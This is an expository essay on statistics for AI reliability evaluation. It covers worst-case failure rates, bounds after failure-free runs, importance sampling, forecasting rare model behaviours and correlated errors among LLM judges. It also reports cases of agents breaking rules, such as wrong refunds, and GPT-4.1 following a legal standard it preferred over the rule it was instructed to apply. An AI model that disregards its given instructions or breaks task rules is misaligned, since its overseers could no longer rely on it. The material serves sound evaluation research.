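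### Describing the worst cases

Each task has its own failure rate, and the mean pass rate combines them into one number. Researchers can report the highest failure rates directly, using either the 95th percentile, which only 5% of tasks exceed, or the average failure rate among the worst 5% of tasks.

The 95th percentile of failure rates can miss rare failures that an average over the worst cases would show, because it doesn't reflect how high the rates above it are. Suppose one judge fails 1% of the time on each of 100 kinds of essay. Its mean failure rate, 95th percentile and average over the worst five kinds are all 1%. A second judge never fails on 98 kinds but fails half the time on the other two. Its mean is also 1%, and its 95th percentile is zero, which looks like an improvement, but its average over the worst five kinds is 20%.

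We can use the same average for harm if we give each run a loss, which is zero if nothing went wrong, and average the largest 1% of losses. This measure is known in finance as expected shortfall. Suppose that in 1,000 refunds an agent makes nine mistakes costing $10 each and one costing $10,000. The mean loss is $10.09 per refund, and the average over the worst ten refunds is $1,009. If a checklist prevents the nine small mistakes, the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the mean loss falls only to $10.00 and the average over the worst ten to $1,000. A checklist that prevented only the large mistake would lower the failure rate only to 0.9% but remove 99% of the loss.

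When each task has only a few runs, the estimated failure rates of the worst-ranked tasks are biased upwards. Milletarì and Kundu point out that tasks with identical true success rates can have different observed ones. If 500 tasks all have a true failure rate of 5% and each gets 20 runs, about eight of them will fail four times or more, so a ranking would list their failure rates as at least 20%. Picking the worst tasks from one batch of runs and measuring their failure rates in another avoids this bias.

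### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and defines twelve measures for them. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

| Dimension | What it asks | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs turn out the same way? | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
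| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | Accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | One minus the Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations) |

The consistency measure is deliberately separate from accuracy, so it is 1 for a task that the agent always fails as well as for one that it always passes. In small samples, it is slightly too high on average. With the five runs per task that the researchers used, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

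The Holistic Agent Leaderboard group tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had climbed steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In its own summary, *Key Findings*, the group suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

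Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. Their safety measure has the same problem on a smaller scale. They rate the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that commits the most serious kind in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the mildest kind in 4%. They also report frequency and severity separately, and those figures are more useful than the combined score. In simulated airline customer service, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

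### What a clean test can show

Suppose a grader has marked 300 different essays and never skipped the word-limit check. If its true rate of omission is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. An omission rate of 1% would produce such a clean record about 5% of the time, so 1% is roughly the upper 95% bound. In general, after n independent runs without a failure, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

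A record with no failures is weak evidence that the failure rate is near zero. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1%, and about 300,000 to support a claim of 99.999% reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such an error to demonstrate. A single omission in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

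Comparing two conditions is harder than bounding one. Suppose a checklist reduces omissions from 1% to 0.2%. For a conventional test (5% significance, 80% power), the number of runs needed in each condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.002, the formula gives about 1,460 independent runs per condition, with about 15 omissions expected without the checklist and three with it. The formula is an approximation that slightly underestimates the runs needed when counts are this small, and a standard correction raises the figure to about 1,700. Omissions ten times rarer would require about ten times as many runs.

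Even if every omission causes a wrong mark, the mean pass rate moves by only 0.8 points. If the grader is otherwise right about 80% of the time, detecting a rise from 80.0% to 80.8% takes about 38,600 runs per condition, because variation in the ordinary errors obscures the change. Counting omissions directly therefore takes about 1/26 as many runs as detecting their effect on the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and for each set-up the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With that much variation, a single run of such a benchmark would not reveal an improvement of 0.8 points.

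### Why new tasks are worth more than repeats

These figures assume independent runs, and Wang's analysis of benchmark noise showed that repeats can't replace new tasks. If an essay's odd layout makes the grader overlook the word limit, it will probably do so on every run. If the 300 clean runs were ten runs on each of 30 essays, and each essay always produced the same outcome, they would provide only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

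Most cases lie between these extremes. Let M be the number of tasks, N the number of runs on each, and ρ the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. The runs are then worth about as much as

MN / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

runs on separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks whose success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 20 runs of each. In this set-up ρ is one third, so the 400 runs are worth about 55. The correct standard error of the mean was 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, which is 2.9 times too small, and adding more runs of the same tasks made the mistake worse.

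After tasks with faulty labels were removed, the airline test by Rabanser and colleagues had 26 tasks, each run five times. An agent with no serious violation in all 130 runs could still have a true rate as high as 2.3% if the runs were independent, or 11% if each task always turned out the same way. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count tasks rather than runs.

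Repeated runs on the same essay are still necessary to measure run-to-run noise and to tell whether a failure happens every time or only sometimes. But someone who can do 1,500 runs and wants to know how often a grader skips a step should use 1,500 different essays.

### Looking where failures are likely

Testers can measure rare failures with fewer runs by oversampling cases that are likely to fail, as long as they correct for the oversampling. This is called importance sampling. Suppose 1% of essays have an appendix, and a grader miscounts the words in a fifth of those and in no others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.2%. A random sample of 1,000 essays would include about ten with an appendix and produce about two failures. If the tester instead chooses the sample so that half the essays have an appendix, there will be about 100 failures. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure,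 because essays with an appendix are 50 times as common in the test as in real life. The estimated failure rate is still 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%, but it is based on about 100 failures instead of two.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examines rare failures on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The failures followed patterns, so a program could learn from a small number of runs which versions of a problem a model was likely to get wrong. In one case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this cut the runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. Problems from a template are easier to search than essays, so the saving would probably be smaller for most model judges.

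The method goes wrong if the search overlooks a type of failure. If the grader also fails on essays with footnotes and the tester has sampled almost none of those, the estimate will usually be too low. When one does appear, its very large weight makes the estimate jump. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which samples a model's possible answers to one fixed prompt instead of sampling prompts, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the test produces plenty of failures.

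Finding failures is easier than estimating how common they are. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts to rerun on a fixed budget, using the results of a few early runs and the similarities between prompts. Finding failures may be enough for a team that only wants to fix a grader.

### Forecasting from a small sample

A grader that will mark a million essays may meet kinds of trouble that 1,000 test essays don't contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before they happen. Their main experiments concerned whether a model would give instructions for making dangerous substances, but the method is general:

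1. For each test query, estimate the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This number can be small but above zero even if the behaviour has never appeared.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line that relates −log(−log p) for these queries to the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the fitted line means that

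−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−b)

for some constants A and b, so −ln Q shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −ln Q has gone from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps of the same size give 2.05, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 13% of the time. If the figure for one query in 1,000 had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast would be about 4%. Small errors in the test data grow as the line gets longer.

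The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If p is the probability that a given query produces the behaviour, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all queries. For 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, that chance is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000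 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but they would matter more to a company that expects a billion queries.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a rare failure rate depends on how the estimate is used. An underestimate can let a real failure through, and an overestimate wastes effort on audits. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score forecasts that can penalise the two errors differently, which seems right for safety checks.

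The method makes two strong assumptions: that the extreme probabilities follow the fitted curve, and that the queries in use resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude, and they didn't test it with queries that changed over time, as they would if students learned what the grader overlooks. To forecast omissions, a teacher would also need to run the grader on each test essay many times to estimate that essay's probability of an omission, and couldn't fit the curve if no essay produced one.

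### A four-way test of a scaffold

Comparing an essay grader's marks with and without a checklist is not enough to show what the checklist does. The checklist also makes the model write more and use more computation, and either could change the marks. Researchers can separate these explanations with four conditions that all use the same essays and the same information about the marking standard.

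| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Free judgment | The model gives a mark, with whatever reasoning it produces unprompted |
| Scaffold | It comments on each item of the checklist, then gives a mark |
| Irrelevant steps | It writes the same amount about features that shouldn't affect the mark, such as how many paragraphs begin with a vowel |
| Averaged free judgments | It gives as many free marks as the cost of one scaffolded mark would buy, and software averages them |

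If the irrelevant steps have the same effect as the scaffold, the scaffold's content isn't causing that effect. If averaging works as well as the scaffold, the scaffold is just one way to make judgments more consistent. The scaffold is worth using only if it does something that neither alternative does, such as reducing bias or preventing omissions.

Such controls can change the conclusion. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) let agents retry failed tasks up to five times, with feedback about what they had misunderstood. GPT-5's mean pass rate rose from 57.6% to 73.0%. But it also rose to 64.5% when the agent was told only that it had failed, so nearly half of the apparent benefit of the feedback came from the extra attempts and from knowing that the task had failed.

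Bias and noise need essays with trusted marks and about ten runs of each in every condition. The obvious estimate of squared bias, the squared gap between the average mark and the trusted one, is too high because the average of a few runs is itself noisy. With K runs and a standard deviation of s, the correction is

bias² = (average mark − trusted mark)² − s²/K

In the earlier invented example, the noise was 6.0 for the free marks and 0.8 for the checklist marks. With ten runs, the uncorrected estimate would be too high by 3.6 for the free marks and by 0.06 for the checklist marks, so the checklist would appear to reduce bias even if it didn't. Averaging five free marks should cut the noise from 6.0 to about 2.7. Researchers can build this condition from spare free runs, as long as they don't use any run twice.

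Measuring omissions requires a separate and much larger set of essays, each marked once. A free judgment may not record which checks the model made, so the test has to infer them from the marks. Researchers could use pairs of essays that differ in a single respect, such as being over the word limit, and see whether the mark changes. Giving the model that check on its own would show whether it failed because it skipped the step or because it can't count. To detect a fall in omissions from 1% to 0.2%, each condition needs the 1,460 essays calculated above, or about 1,770 with an adjustment for two main comparisons.

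Every condition uses the same essays, so the analysis can compare results essay by essay. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues make this kind of comparison with McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks that only one condition handles reliably with the number that only the other does. Six changes, all in the same direction, are enough for significance (p = 0.03). If omissions always recurred on the same essays and the checklist never caused new ones, about 1,000 essays would be enough. The test can also detect losses that an average could hide. When the researchers removed sampling randomness from three small agents, one reliably solved a net 20 more tasks and another a net 20 fewer.

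A severity score needs weights fixed before anyone sees the results, and it can show a difference between averaging and the checklist that the other scores miss. Suppose a grader without the checklist overlooks the word limit in 5% of runs and then gives ten marks too many. A checklist that works prevents the error. Averaging the marks from five runs without the checklist spreads the error across more essays, so 23% get at least two marks too many, and the average error stays at half a mark per essay. If harm is proportional to the error, averaging doesn't reduce it. But if only errors of more than five marks do harm, because they change a student's grade, averaging reduces the share of essays affected from one in 20 to about one in 860, since at least three of the five runs have to miss the limit.

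## What follows when a consistent judge is wrong?

A team that can't check every verdict may rerun its judge and send a person only the cases where the runs disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's usual verdict is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. It returns its usual verdict 70% of the time on those cases and 98% of the time on the other 900. Five runs then disagree on about 83 of the wrong cases and 86 of the right ones, so a person who reviews those 169 cases will see most of the errors. Now suppose a scaffold raises the rate to 99% on the wrong cases and 99.9% on the right ones, but changes no usual verdict. Five runs now disagree on only nine or ten cases, about five of which are errors, so the other 95 errors are never reviewed.

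When a consistent judge is wrong, averaging more runs doesn't help, because nearly every run makes the same error. Without the scaffold, a changed answer was a useful warning, as it was with the fingerprint examiners. Losing that warning might be acceptable if the scaffold also corrected some of the wrong verdicts the model usually gave, but the reruns wouldn't show whether it had corrected any.

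### Errors that repeat in every run

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if the model gives it at temperature zero and then gives an answer with the same meaning in all 15 further runs at temperature 0.5. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. The larger models' remaining errors were therefore harder to find by rerunning the models.

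They also tested four kinds of error detector on four models. The table shows the chance that each detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector in the last row also uses a second model.

| Detector | What it uses | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
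| Token probability | How probable the model found its own answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | The probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | The same, plus a second model's internal activity as it reads the answer | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

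Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because self-consistent errors are those on which repeated answers agree, while right answers sometimes vary and so look more suspicious. In the other rows, asking the model whether its answer is true still works a little, and the probe works fairly well, but the probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. It also did worse on unfamiliar material, scoring 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors when Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. The models were fairly small and answered factual questions, so the figures may not carry over to current model judges.

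### Does a second model help?

A second model helped in that experiment, and Tan and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This strict count, though, excludes questions where Llama gave the same wrong answer in most runs but not all.

Much of the benefit may also come from the second model being better rather than just different. For one test of Qwen2.5 7B, the original probe scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination did not use the original probe at all.

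The results are much less encouraging for judges that apply a rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-rated texts and checked how three language models had judged the same 84 items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, 50.3% would have matched, based on how often each model gave the same answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. This baseline is high because the judges mostly rated texts lower than people did, so they would often have erred in the same direction anyway.

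The overlap was nearly as large with more expensive models (94.8%) and no smaller with more reasoning (97.2%). For confident errors by another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the overlap was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. Taking the median verdict of several judges never reliably beat the most accurate judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated keeping Jev's confident verdicts and sending the doubtful ones to a language model. With the cheaper language models, this often saved more than half the cost, but it gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct labels to choose the cut-off.

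Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Several people had rated the texts behind 72 of Jev's confident mistakes, and they had disagreed on 62 of them. On a set of learner essays, 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from Jev or any of the three language models. The human raters may have followed a convention that the written criteria left out. If so, adding another judge with the same criteria would help little, because it would lack the same information.

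Models also make the same mistakes without a rubric. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Two models with no publicly stated connection chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

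Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models' errors should match, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If models that got a question wrong chose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two models that erred independently would match 54% of the time when both were wrong (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models seem to err alike. But for someone who wants a second opinion, a shared error is as much of a problem when it comes from a tempting wrong answer as when it comes from shared training data.

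Neither study tests whether scaffolds cause shared errors. Kim and colleagues did not vary the procedure, and Rao and Callison-Burch gave every judge the same criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch came closest when they let the language models read the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time, but the overlap with Jev hardly changed (96.8%). A proper test would run several models with and without the same rubric and count matching errors in each condition. This would be worth doing because Han and Kim's rewritten rubric made judges agree more with one another on summaries but no more with experts.

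### Correcting the total

A judge that is wrong at a known rate can still give a good estimate of how many answers are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from 1978 that deals with imperfect tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then

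share passed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

provided that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Suppose people label a sample of answers and find that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It then passes 660 of 1,000 new answers. The corrected share is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.6, or 60%. The full breakdown would be:

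| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Incorrect answers | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The raw pass rate of 66% was too high because the 120 false passes outnumbered the 60 false fails. At these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are correct and too low when more than 75% are. It also understates differences between systems. A system with 80% correct answers would pass 78% of the time, so its true lead of 20 points over this system would appear as 12.

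The correction doesn't identify which of the 660 passed answers are the 120 false passes, so a passed answer picked at random still has an 82% chance of being correct. The estimated number of errors also doesn't measure how much harm they do, so severity has to be measured separately.

An error on a scale can be easier to fix. In the invented essay example, the checklist marks were about seven points too low and hardly varied. If the gap were seven points on every essay, the teacher could add seven to each mark and almost eliminate the error. The ten free marks for the same essay would still be scattered after a similar adjustment. Consistency is an advantage here, but only if the bias is the same for all essays. If plain essays lose ten points and eloquent ones lose four, adding seven leaves the plain essays three points too low and the eloquent ones three points too high.

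The corrected total is less precise than the raw one looks. Let p be the share passed, n the number of new answers, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the labelled sample. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 new answers and a labelled sample of 120 correct and 80 incorrect ones, the 95% margin is about ±10 points. If those 200 labelled answers were a random sample of the same material, counting the correct ones by hand would give ±7 points. In that case, using a judge this inaccurate makes the estimate less precise. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the margin would be just under ±5 points, which is better than the hand count. The labels are also more valuable if they can be reused for later tests,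 because the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, while a hand count applies only to the material it came from.

That requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, which is different from giving consistent verdicts. People can estimate these rates just as well for a judge that flips at random. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can still be more lenient on one topic than on another. A scaffold would help if it kept the rates steady across topics, but rerunning the judge on the same answers can't measure that.

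Shared errors are one reason the rates may change. Kim and colleagues used some models' own answers to mark other models, and found that these judges overrated weaker models, especially ones from the same company. This happens because a judge passes a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Suppose the judge in the example has a specificity of only 0.5 for a weaker model from its own company, whose answers are also 60% correct. The judge passes 74% of those answers, and correcting with the old specificity gives an estimated accuracy of 73% instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each combination of judge and judged model against trusted labels.

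### Treating like cases alike

If the 1,000 answers came from students, correcting the total would not help the 60 who failed unfairly. One defence of a consistent judge is that it treats like cases alike. Two students who give the same answer get the same mark, and both can see in advance what the judge rewards. Consistent mistakes also form a pattern that someone can find and correct for everybody, whereas random mistakes may each look like bad luck.

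Agreement between runs isn't enough for equal treatment, because a judge with a steady position bias still treats equally good answers differently. Equal treatment means that irrelevant differences don't affect the result, so testing it requires pairs of different cases as well as repeated runs of one case.

Lawyers have long debated how much to sacrifice for uniformity, usually by comparing rules with standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) explains that lawmakers settle the content of a rule in advance, while a court settles the content of a standard after somebody has acted. A rule can therefore be too broad or too narrow. The limit of 50 punishes a safe driver on an empty road and permits a dangerous one in fog. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the law's level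 of detail as a separate question, since a rule may contain many exceptions. By analogy, a rubric with a fixed formula is a rule, and a holistic judgment applies a standard. A longer rubric could make finer distinctions, but somebody would have to foresee them.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, compared models with judges under two kinds of law, rules and standards. In an earlier experiment, 61 US federal judges had decided which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. Kansas capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska would have allowed the full $750,000. Judges in the Wyoming version had to follow a rule, which applied the law of the place where the accident happened. Judges in the South Dakota version had to follow a standard, which applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters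 took this to be the state where both parties lived.

The judges reached the legally expected result 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached it in all 200 runs, 25 on each of eight versions of the case. These results show great consistency, but because all eight versions involve the same dispute, they are weaker evidence of how often the models would be right on other disputes. GPT-4.1, an older model, shows how a model can be consistently wrong. It always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, so rerunning it on a Wyoming case would have produced the same wrong result each time. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have preferred the law of the shared home state, whatever the instructions required.

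It is less clear that the human judges were wrong whenever they departed from the expected result. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. They also deviated more under the standard than under the rule. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard allows only one answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, which seems a reasonable use of discretion. If the standard does allow more than one answer, GPT-5 treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and its perfect score partly reflects how the experiment defined a correct answer.

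Discretion doesn't excuse departures from the Wyoming rule, however. In one version of the case, the rule required the cap, so a judge had to break the rule to avoid the cap, as Posner and Saran point out. Only a third of the judges who saw that version followed the rule, though few judges saw each version.

Other experiments found a similar rigidity. In *Judge AI*, by Posner and Saran (2026), GPT-4o followed precedent in a war crimes appeal and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic. Law students had done much the same, but sympathy had swayed 31 federal judges. Posner later asked in a lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, "Would you want law students to be judges?" *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, by Katz and Zamir (2026), compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with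 about 50,000 decisions. The models varied much less than people did. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Requiring reasons, a simple procedural scaffold, affected people but had little effect on the models.

Whether this rigidity is a fault depends partly on how bad rules get changed. In 2019, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Judges who had applied the cap in every earlier case would have treated injured people equally but awarded them all too little. Legal realists argue that judges who bend rules for the sake of justice help the law develop. But an injured person can still challenge a rule that every judge applies, and uniform application may make its effects easier to see. Judges who quietly avoid a rule help the people in front of them but may leave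 it in force for others.

A uniform mistake does the most damage when a person faces the same judge repeatedly. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a tenth of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will wrongly reject about one qualified applicant in 100,000. If they share one perfectly consistent judge, they will all reject the same one in ten. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same, but with a shared judge they all fall on the same people, and applying elsewhere doesn't help.

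Kim and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would be expected to get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none. These figures don't measure how many rejections were wrong, because 20 firms with perfect judgment would also all reject the same 75%. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that applicants can gain on average when firms rank them alike, since people who get offers have more of them to choose from. That average gain doesn't help a qualified applicant whom every firm has rejected for the same mistaken reason.
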